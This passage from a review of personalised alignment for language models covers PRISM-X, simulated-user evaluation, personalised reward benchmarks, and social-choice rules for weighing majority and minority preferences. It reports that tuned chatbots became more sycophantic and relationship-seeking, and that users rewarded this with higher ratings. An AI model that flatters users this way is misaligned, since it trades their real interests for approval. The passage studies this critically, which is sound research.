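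### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

Held-out comparisons measure whether a model can predict choices between existing responses, not whether people prefer what a personalised chatbot writes. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, about two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries took part.

Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

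- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- the same model tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences together
- the same model tuned with an embedding for each participant
- an untuned Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

They did this in four conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. First they chose the best of four responses to their opening message. After talking to each model, they ranked the conversations, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's access.

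| Measure, compared with the generic model | Individual tuning | Pooled tuning | Personal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being chosen on the first response | 1.46 times | 1.31 times | 0.80 times |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning achieved about three-quarters of the gain in ratings and payments. Individual tuning added 1.5 rating points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.035). Its advantage on the first response was borderline (p = 0.054 after correction), and the two tuned models did not differ significantly in the rankings after full conversations.

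Even the extra 1.5 points may not all come from tailoring the model to the participant. Individual tuning also trained the model with learned embeddings and a second loss term. No participants talked to a model that used someone else's embedding, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the right embedding from the effect of training with embeddings.

Response length explains some of the differences. The tuned models' first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted ones, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Length alone would give the tuned models odds of about 1.25 relative to the generic model and the prompted ones about 0.82, close to the observed 1.31 for pooled tuning and 0.80 for prompting. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, individual tuning kept a significant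 advantage over the generic model, while the advantage of pooled tuning shrank more. This is the study's best evidence that the individual embeddings contributed something.

The poor result for prompting comes from tests of small open models with unoptimised prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models.

Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily and flattered users. GPT-5.4 graded the models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the tuned ones scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy than the untuned ones, 0.63 higher for seeking a social relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. A higher rating in a short conversation may therefore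 partly reflect flattery, which people may enjoy even when it doesn't serve them well. The scores compare both tuned models with both untuned ones, so they don't show whether individual tuning produces more sycophancy than pooled tuning.

### Simulated users miss individual differences

Researchers often test personalised models on simulated people because real participants are expensive and hard to bring back. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's profile and stated preferences. In one version, the simulator ranked the participant's real conversations. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the four models.

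Both versions reproduced the models' overall popularity closely, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human results. They were much worse at predicting individuals:

| Who or what predicts the participant's ranking | Favourite model correct | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Simulator reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulator holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
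| Chance | 25% | 0 |

The simulator that read the real conversations also ranked individual and pooled tuning in the opposite order from the human participants, and this is the comparison that matters most here. List position also affected the simulated rankings. In the version that held its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last as best in 7.2%. The human participants showed only a mild preference for the last position.

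Simulated people can still help check whether a method works under its own assumptions. Bose and colleagues simulated users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models. LoRe predicted 93.8% of the choices of the most diverse users, while a pooled model predicted 86.4%. These users' tastes were weighted averages of a few reward functions, as LoRe assumes, so the result has the same limitation as crowdGPPL's simulations.

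### Benchmarks that report gains from personalisation

Other studies of real users are more favourable to personalisation, but they select users and comparisons differently. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built PersonalRewardBench from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They kept people with at least five comparisons and used GPT-4o-mini to select questions whose best answer might depend on who was asking. They then kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This last filter should favour personalisation because it removes pairs with an obvious winner, although judges may also disagree about pairs that are hard to tell apart.

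SynthesizeMe has a language model write a description of each user from their past comparisons, then adds the description and some of those comparisons to a judge's prompt. With an untuned Llama 3.3 70B judge, the best version raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra comparison a user supplied.

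These gains may come from learning what the crowd prefers rather than individual tastes. An untuned judge hasn't been fitted to the crowd's preferences, and a few examples from any user would provide some information about them. The results for tuned reward models fit this explanation. After Ryan and colleagues tuned a model on the pooled data, adding descriptions and examples changed its accuracy by no more than the margin of error, and sometimes lowered it.

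The pooled model also beat three earlier personalised methods by several points, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to them because the pooled model could train on the full datasets, including users with too few comparisons for personalisation.

Cai and colleagues used a different approach, *meta reward modelling*, which learns starting weights that adapt well to a new user after one small update. During training, it gives extra influence to users whose choices are hard to predict. They kept 1,287 PRISM participants with at least six conversations, and 40 annotators who had each compared at least 50 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each annotator supplied thousands of labels, but they used only 100 or 150 per person to train the shared parts and 50 to adapt to each new person.

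The table compares each individual method with a pooled or shared version on the same test data. Both of Cai and colleagues' models use the same Skywork embeddings, and the results for Ryan and colleagues' models are from the 70B versions.

| Method and data | Pooled or shared | With individual information |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PRISM, as published | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, Community Alignment | about 67% | about 67% |
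| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, Chatbot Arena | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| Meta reward modelling, PRISM | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Meta reward modelling, Reddit, 100 labels each | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modelling, Reddit, 150 labels each | 68.1% | 69.3% |

Apart from LoRe's disputed result, the gains are at most 1.2 points. Cai and colleagues report a larger improvement with newer embeddings, but those embeddings also make the unpersonalised Skywork model more accurate. Their gains on Reddit are more convincing than those on PRISM because accuracy for new users also rose as those users gave more examples. None of the paper's three ablations tests the shared starting weights without adapting them to the user, so some of the gain over the pooled model may come from better starting weights.

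Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *P-GenRM* an average improvement of 2.31% over the previous best results on existing personalisation benchmarks. Their model reads some of the user's past comparisons and any stated preferences, then writes scoring criteria before judging a response. It can also average several judgements, including some based on similar users, which adds about another 3%. Averaging noisy judgements would probably help a model without information about users too, so this further gain can't be credited entirely to that information.

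### Why are the gains so small?

The simplest explanation is that each person gave too few labels, and this probably accounts for part of the result on PRISM. Suppose the shared preference alone predicts 67% of choices, and people also differ along one known component, with differences 30% as large as those due to the shared preference. By a rough calculation under Bradley-Terry, knowing everyone's weight on that component exactly would raise accuracy by only about 0.8 points. Estimating the weights from 15 comparisons per person would raise it by about 0.2 points, and from 135 comparisons by about 0.6.

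A gain of 0.2 points would be unlikely to show up in PRISM. Community Alignment users supplied about 135 training comparisons each, and a gain of 0.6 points would be three times the standard deviation that Eldagla and colleagues reported. A shortage of labels is therefore a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, although having to learn the component as well would reduce the gain. People could still have moderate individual tastes that barely affect how often a model picks the right response.

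Noisy answers limit how accurately any model can predict people's choices. In PRISM-X, participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations had a τ of 0.57, so they agreed on about 79% of pairs. If people judge single responses about as consistently, a pooled model with 67% accuracy is closer to the practical limit than a comparison with 100% suggests. Noise also harms individual terms more than shared ones, because each person's terms are estimated from only a few answers. Changing tastes are a less likely cause of prediction errors in PRISM-X, where 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described their preferences.

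The embeddings may also explain the null results from models that only reweight them. Skywork was trained to give one score for everyone, which does little to make its embeddings record features that some people like and others dislike. The planted tastes can't test this explanation, because the embeddings contained them by design. But PRISM-X trained the whole language model, and SynthesizeMe gave a tuned model written descriptions of users. Both could use features that Skywork's embeddings lack, yet their gains over pooling were also small.

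Individual weights also matter little when two responses are too alike. PRISM's original responses were limited to 50 words, and after the first turn participants compared two samples from the same model. Such pairs may differ little in style or values, so people with different tastes would often choose the same one. The simulated users judged responses written to be high or low on each of ten concepts, and the individual terms worked well for them. None of these studies varied how different the responses were while keeping the people the same, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

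Some of the agreement is real. The shared direction worked equally well in both halves of the Community Alignment sample and on new users, and people in 52 countries preferred a model tuned on everybody's choices. A pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly, through their prompts. If people who want practical advice ask different questions from those who want debate, the model can learn to answer each kind of question differently without data on who is asking.

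Yet the comparisons contain some information about individuals. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether descriptions inferred from PRISM users' choices matched what those users had said they wanted. With the largest model, 56.1% matched, compared with 46–47% when the researchers paired descriptions with the wrong users. So real agreement can't be the whole explanation either. To separate agreement from the effects of noise and of similar responses, researchers could have the same people judge deliberately varied responses twice, then test whether each person's own weights predict the second set of answers better than somebody else's.

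## Choosing between the consensus and the individual

The developer of a system that estimates both a consensus and each person's own preferences has to decide how much to use each. Part of this decision is statistical. We can use data to determine how far to trust the few answers Alice has given when predicting what she will choose. The rest is a choice of values about whom to serve when people want different things, and it would remain even if we knew everyone's preferences exactly. A developer who strengthens the individual part of a model because it predicts better has addressed only the statistical part of the decision.

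### How far to trust a person's own answers

The calculation is simplest with numerical ratings. Suppose we want to know how much Alice likes detailed answers from a chatbot. She has rated n of them, with an average of ȳ. Across the population, people's true values have mean μ and variance τ², and each rating is the person's true value plus noise with variance σ². We estimate Alice's value as B·ȳ + (1 − B)·μ, where B is the weight on her own ratings. The expected squared error, averaged over people, is

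B² · σ²/n + (1 − B)² · τ².

The first term comes from the noise in Alice's ratings, and the second from treating her like everybody else. The error is smallest when

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), with k = σ²/τ².

So k is the noise variance divided by τ², the variance between people, and it equals the number of ratings at which Alice's average and the population's count equally. With k = 20, her average gets a weight of 0.2 after five ratings and 0.92 after 225. If her five ratings average 4.5 and the population averages 3.5, the best estimate is 3.7. As people become more alike, τ² shrinks, k grows, and the weight on her average goes to zero for any fixed number of ratings.

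The table gives the expected squared error when τ² is 1 and σ² is 20.

| Ratings from the person | Population mean only | Own average only | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 225 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With five ratings, relying on Alice's ratings alone gives four times as much error as ignoring them, and the best weighting of her ratings and the consensus gives only a fifth less error than ignoring them. The priors in crowdGPPL pull estimates towards the group for the same reason. Pairwise comparisons have no formula this simple, though, because how much we learn from an answer depends on how far apart the two items are.

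*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) compared small neural networks trained separately for each person with ones trained on everyone's labels together, using 30 labels per person. In one task, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully. The separate networks scored 59% and the pooled one 48%, where chance is 50%. In another task, nine people decided what a driverless car should do in moral dilemmas. The pooled networks scored 77%, and the separate ones scored 79% or 67%, depending on the type of network.

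People agreed more about the car than about respect, so pooling should have worked better for the car, and it did. But disagreement alone can't explain why the pooled network failed on respect. Participants agreed more often than chance would predict, so a network that had learned the majority's judgements would have scored above 50%.

### Whom to serve when preferences conflict

Now suppose we know everyone's utilities exactly. In the earlier example with two blocs, 70 people value X at 1, 30 value it at −1, and all 100 value Y at 0.3.

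| Who gets what | Average utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets X | 0.40 | −1 |
| Everyone gets Y | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Each person gets their favourite | 0.79 | 0.3 |

Giving people their favourites leaves nobody worse off than either single choice would, but the system must know who wants what. If it picks the right item for 90% of each bloc, the average utility is still 0.70, but three people who hate X get it, so the lowest utility is back at −1. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, the average is lower than if everyone got X.

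The table also includes only the value each person gets from their own item. Suppose each person who gets X lowers the value for each of the other 99 people by 0.01. The average under personalisation then falls from 0.79 to about 0.10, and giving everyone Y is better. Users' comparisons wouldn't reveal this harm, because the people harmed never judged the responses. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, give the example of someone who adapts a language model to write misogynistic comments in bulk and posts them online.

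A high fitted utility also does not show that a response is good for the person who chose it, since PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models. Kirk and colleagues also worry that if chatbots confirm what each user already believes about vaccines, people may lose a common basis for discussing public health. They argue mostly by analogy with social media and recommender systems, so the risk is a reason for caution rather than a measured effect of personalised chatbots.

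Sometimes everyone has to get the same result, as with Community Notes or an online community's moderation rules, so somebody has to choose between what the 70 prefer and what the 30 prefer.

### Maximising the average

An average-maximiser gives everyone X, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends maximising the average with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, so that the person acts as if maximising expected utility. It also assumes that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms and treat everyone symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities, which gives the same order as the average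 when the population is fixed.

A long-standing objection is that society's preferences need not satisfy those axioms. If Alice and Bob want the same item equally and only one can have it, the sum of their utilities is the same whether we give it to Alice or toss a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but a ranking based on the sum treats the two options as equal. Treating people symmetrically also requires a common unit of utility, which comparisons don't provide.

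Choosing the policy with the higher average can also easily leave a minority worse off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows why in a short lemma comparing two policies, where the first leaves a share ε of people Δ worse off than the second does and everyone else Δ better off. The first policy's average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so it is chosen whenever ε is below one half, however badly off the smaller group already is. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) objects to the procedure itself, because the way developers construct an objective shouldn't systematically disadvantage any group.

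A defender of averaging can answer that it gives every person the same weight, and that protecting one group more means counting others less. Much of the criticism of "averaging" is actually about pooled rewards, which don't always maximise average utility, as the Borda theorem showed.

### Protecting the worst-off group

The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest utility, so it gives everyone Y. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this rule to groups of annotators in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They point out that even knowing each group's reward perfectly does not determine what a single language model should do.

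The method begins with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that makes that person's choices most probable, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model in rounds. Each round finds the group of annotators with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

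In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the training data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review suited both.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When one simulated group outnumbered the other ten to one, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the tuned model over the untuned one. Group B is the minority in the last column.

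| Preference set and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Set 1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Set 2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Set 2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Set 3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Set 3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The first and last columns differ greatly for group B, but MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. All six differences from the middle column favour MaxMin-RLHF. However, the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, and only one of the differences is larger than that.

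Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review test with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The minority needed a share of about 20% to come close to parity with the majority. This happens because the method fits a separate reward model to each group, and the error from limited data falls only with the square root of the number of labels. A group with 100 labels therefore has about three times the error of one with 900. When the worst-off group is small, MaxMin-RLHF is optimizing an inaccurate estimate of what that group wants.

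Mukherjee and colleagues propose a low-rank model with groups in place of users, so that a small group's reward model also draws on everyone else's data. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. Their analysis assumes that the developer knows each annotator's group.

Even with better estimates, we can't tell from comparisons what the egalitarian rule would choose, a problem that Shirali and colleagues identified. If we add 2 to all the utilities of the 30 people who dislike X, their choices stay the same, but the lowest utility becomes 1 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the rule switches to X. One way around this is to measure each group's gain over a common starting point, such as the untuned model's responses, but the choice of starting point then affects which group counts as worst off.

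The rule can also impose large losses for a tiny benefit. If 99 people value X at 1 and one person values it at 0.2, while everybody values Y at 0.3, it chooses Y. The 99 people then lose 0.7 each so that one person can gain 0.1. *Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes a compromise, which is to train against the least favourable mix of preferences in a restricted family. Loosening the restriction moves the result towards the pure egalitarian rule, and how far to loosen it is again a value judgement.

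### Letting simulated juries vote

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes choosing each response by vote. The developer fits a low-rank reward model like LoRe's but allows negative weights. For each prompt, the language model drafts several candidate responses. A jury of individual people's reward models ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, the developer collects a small batch of new comparisons and fits weights for new jurors, without relearning the basis functions.

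The main argument for this design is transparency. An auditor can see how each juror ranked the candidates, and the operator can change the jury or the voting rule, whereas a pooled reward hides both. Voting also uses only rankings, so it doesn't matter that the level and unit of each person's utilities are undetermined. But voting doesn't account for strength of preference, and it doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If all 100 people in the example sat on the jury, X would win 70 to 30.

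Freedman tested the design on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, giving them hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. Juries of 30 voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Each vote used four rules:

- Plurality counts first choices.
- Borda is the points count that a pooled reward implicitly follows.
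- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.
- Copeland picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests.

In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century usually chose the same winner under all four voting rules. Juries with members from all three centuries did so for only one question in three. On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth-century jury's answer under plurality and instant runoff, but the twentieth-century jury's answer under Borda and Copeland. On these questions, whoever picks the voting rule can therefore determine which century's moral views the mixed jury's answer reflects.

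Freedman suggests that the choice of rule matters more when jurors are diverse, but the results only partly support this. The twentieth-century jurors disagreed almost as much as the mixed ones (average rank correlations between jurors were 0.08 to 0.09), yet all four rules gave the same result for them on all three questions. The pattern of disagreement seems to matter as well as the amount.

Plurality has a weakness here because language models tend to write several versions of the same answer. If three near-copies of X split the 70 votes into 24, 23 and 23, Y wins with 30. Instant runoff avoids this by transferring votes between the copies, which is why Freedman prefers it.

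A jury that covers past periods also lags behind the population's current values. Freedman proves that if values move by at most δ per period and the jury covers the last ω periods, this lag adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury's values and the population's. With five periods, it adds at most 2δ. A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population.

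All this assumes that the jurors' reward models capture how people differ. In data from real users of language models, Eldagla and colleagues found that individual weights predicted choices no better than the shared direction. A jury of such models might mostly repeat the consensus, or its members might disagree because of noise in the weights. Freedman warns that unrepresentative results could appear democratically legitimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the work connecting social choice to methods like these is still at the preprint stage.

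### Personalising within limits

Kirk and colleagues would let people have their favourites, but only within limits that others set. Their 2023 framework has three tiers, and a lower tier can't override a higher one:

1. The company that provides the model must block content that is likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
2. That company, or one that builds an application on the model, may add its own restrictions and requirements. It could require every version to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
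3. Users decide the rest. They could have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but not one that breaks a rule from the tiers above.

In the example, the 70 would keep X unless a higher tier ruled it out because of the harm it does to others.

Shrinkage can't enforce such limits. A model that gives a new user's harmful preferences a weight of 0.2 will raise that weight to 0.92 after enough consistent answers. P-DPO's α has a similar limitation, because it divides training between generic and individual embeddings without holding any behaviour fixed for everyone.

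Local law sets the limits in the top tier, so a government that bans criticism of itself could extend the ban to every chatbot in the country. Companies set the limits in the middle tier, and their users may have no say. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, puts an objective floor first and allows adaptation only above it. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a great many preferences that people have. Such a floor needn't follow local law, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it and persuade people who disagree.

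Limits on content also don't prevent some harms. One flattering reply can be acceptable, but a year of nothing else can harm the user. Kirk and colleagues list dependence, loss of privacy and profiling among the risks. Profiling is a direct concern for low-rank models that use features such as age or region, because they may assign people to a category without their consent.

Kirk and colleagues present the framework as a policy argument and didn't test it. It seems the strongest of these positions for matters such as tone, length and reading level, where the user bears nearly all the consequences, because it keeps most of the benefit in the last row of the X and Y table. It helps much less when one decision binds everybody, because the limits can exclude some options but choosing among the rest still requires a rule such as the average, the egalitarian rule or a vote.

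### Reflecting before modelling

All these positions take people's preferences as given. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) explicitly doesn't claim that a personalised model produces results its user would endorse on reflection. Blair and colleagues go further and argue that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences as they think. If so, quick comparisons may record opinions that people haven't properly formed.

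Their system, built on GPT-3.5, shows a person several examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for comments. It then suggests features the person seems to be relying on and others worth considering, and the person explains why these do or don't matter. If their view changes, they go through the examples again. Next, the system asks about the case it is most uncertain about. Finally, the language model reads the whole conversation and judges new cases on the person's behalf.

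Blair and colleagues compared this with a similar system that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

| Task | Participants | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 21 | 68% | 59% |
| Driverless-car dilemmas | 9 | 65% | 53% |

The first difference is fairly secure (p = 0.002). The second is borderline (p = 0.05), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points. The dialogue used only four to six examples per person, so it may suit people who won't label many examples. But with 30 labels per person, the better of the separate neural networks reached 79% on the car dilemmas, well above the reflective system. All the participants came from one university, and none of the tasks involved judging a chatbot's text.

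Higher accuracy also doesn't show that reflection brought out preferences people already had. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. If the system had persuaded them to adopt its own definition, it would also have become better at predicting their labels. Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting labels before the dialogue and again some weeks later, and by randomising which features the system suggests. If people's later labels depend on which features the system suggested, the dialogue is giving them new preferences as well as clarifying existing ones.

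## Whose preferences enter the consensus

These approaches all use people's comparisons to estimate a consensus, individual preferences or both. Whether the consensus reflects a person's values depends on who gives comparisons, how many they give, which responses they see, and the existing biases of the language model the reward model is built on.

### Who gives the comparisons

Most of the results on real users came from PRISM and Community Alignment. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. They matched 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to census data on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries with quotas to balance the world's regions. The sample still skews towards White, Western and educated people, partly because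 the UK and US groups are large.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Its comparisons came from 3,603 annotators, whom the researchers hired through a data-labelling platform. Eldagla and colleagues give a figure of 15,000 people in five countries for the dataset, but that figure comes from a separate survey that the polling company YouGov ran for the same project.

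| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons, one per set of responses | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

PRISM tested how much the choice of raters affects the ranking of the 21 chatbots its participants had used. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

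Model rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. People with different backgrounds also tend to raise different topics. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and participants in the US asked more about abortion than those anywhere else. A group of raters therefore influences the consensus through the questions it asks as well as the ratings it gives.

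In another test, Kirk and colleagues let a small group pick the chatbot it rated highest, then measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 made worse choices than groups of 100. A group of 100 men chose less well for the US sample as a whole than a representative group of 100. The choices of 100 White participants suited the whole sample slightly better than those of a representative group but left non-White participants worse off, so a developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-White group.

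No choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving the response a US participant liked best among the four or so on screen. These tests compared finished chatbots, though, rather than reward models trained on different groups of raters.

### How much each person counts

A pooled fit adds up the loss over all comparisons, so people who make more comparisons have more influence. Suppose 10 heavy raters each make 225 comparisons between a detailed and a short answer, and choose the detailed one 80% of the time. The other 90 raters make 15 each and choose the detailed one 30% of the time. The heavy raters are a tenth of the people but supply 2,250 of the 3,600 comparisons.

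| What gets equal weight | Weighted share choosing the detailed answer | Utility gap | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 61% | 0.46 | Detailed |
| Each person who rated | 35% | −0.62 | Short |
| Each user, if half of all users resemble the heavy raters | 55% | 0.20 | Detailed |

Giving each person equal weight reverses the result. The developer can do this by dividing each comparison's loss by the number of comparisons its rater gave, as LoRe does. The estimate becomes noisier because the light raters' few answers now carry most of the weight. If the answers are independent, the 3,600 comparisons give about the same precision as 1,650 equally weighted ones.

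Giving each rater equal weight doesn't represent users equally if the raters differ from the users. The last row corrects for such a difference, and the detailed answer leads again. A developer therefore has to decide which population the consensus should represent before choosing weights. Reweighting also can't recover the preferences of groups missing from the data. For example, PRISM has no participants who don't speak English.

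How strongly the model shrinks individual terms can change whose preferences most influence the consensus. If it shrinks everyone's deviation to zero, the shared term is the pooled fit, and the gap is 0.46. If it lets people deviate freely and makes the shared term their average, the gap is −0.62. A modeller who strengthens the penalty on deviations to improve predictions may also move the consensus towards the heavy raters.

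This probably applies to Reward Basis Decomposition. Its individual deviations made almost no difference on real data, so its shared direction is likely to be close to a pooled fit. Eldagla and colleagues used only English-language Community Alignment users with at least 50 comparisons, so the shared direction also leaves out people who made fewer comparisons and two-thirds of the dataset.

The imbalance should be smaller in PRISM, whose participants were each asked for six conversations, than in a system like Community Notes, where a tenth of raters supply most of the ratings.

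### Which responses people get to compare

People can express a preference only between the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both responses are secular, they don't differ on faith, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same whatever weight the reward gives to faith. A penalty may then set that weight to zero, or training may leave it near its starting value. Either way, the raters' views on faith have no effect.

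The YouGov survey tested how common this problem might be. It used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most had responses that varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey:

- traditional and religious values against secular and rational ones
- economic and physical security (survival) against individual autonomy (self-expression).

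For each of 20 prompts, participants chose among four responses: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. In every country, people's average choices varied widely in all directions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed the answers on the same dimensions. In English, nearly all the models leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.

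That figure may exaggerate the mismatch. If the prompts were evenly divided, each participant saw only about seven per dimension. The score of someone who picked at random among the three written responses would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the spread among people is therefore noise, while the models' scores are less noisy because they average over more prompts.

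A more direct measure is whether a set of four responses offers a choice of values. When the researchers sampled each response independently, as in most preference datasets, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included one that favoured survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither dimension. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

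An experiment tested whether the variety of responses affects what a model can learn, using three versions of PRISM with the same prompts. One version had independent responses from a single model, another had PRISM's original independent responses from 21 models, and the third had diverse responses from a single model. GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on either version with independent responses hardly moved a model towards that value, with win rates against the untuned model near 50%. With the diverse responses, win rates rose to about 70–90%.

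GPT-4o labelled the training data and graded the results, and it applied one value consistently. The experiment therefore shows that independent sampling can hide a strong preference, but it doesn't show how much a real crowd's consensus would change. Community Alignment used the diverse method for three of the four opening responses in each conversation, yet individual terms didn't improve predictions there either. Similar responses are therefore unlikely to be the only reason individual terms failed on PRISM.

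### Acceptable answers that lose the comparison

A comparison records only which answer a person prefers, even when they think several are good. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden Consensus*, using questions on which Malaysians may reasonably differ. For example, some people would say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and others would say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

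For each prompt, three of 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the top response would discard the other acceptable ones. The response in position C was the top response on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The share of prompts with two or more majority-supported responses, 79%, mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, which they did 65% of the time. If every judgement were an independent draw at that rate, we would expect a share of about 80%. So the figure doesn't by itself show that the discarded answers represent different cultural perspectives, although participants' written reasons suggest that some do. On 44 prompts there was no single top response, so the tie-breaking rule also affected how many wins each position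 got.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, which would score every answer instead of keeping only the winner. Two equally popular answers can get the same score, and the usual penalty for departing from the starting model then preserves their relative frequency. If the starting model gives the 1957 answer nine times as often as the 1963 answer, and both have the same reward, an ideally tuned model will still give it nine times as often, so the balance between the two comes from the starting model rather than the raters.

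### What the base model already favours

A reward model also inherits tendencies from the pretrained *base model* it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured these tendencies in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words about *agency*, such as success and skills, with those of words about *communion*, such as love and friends.

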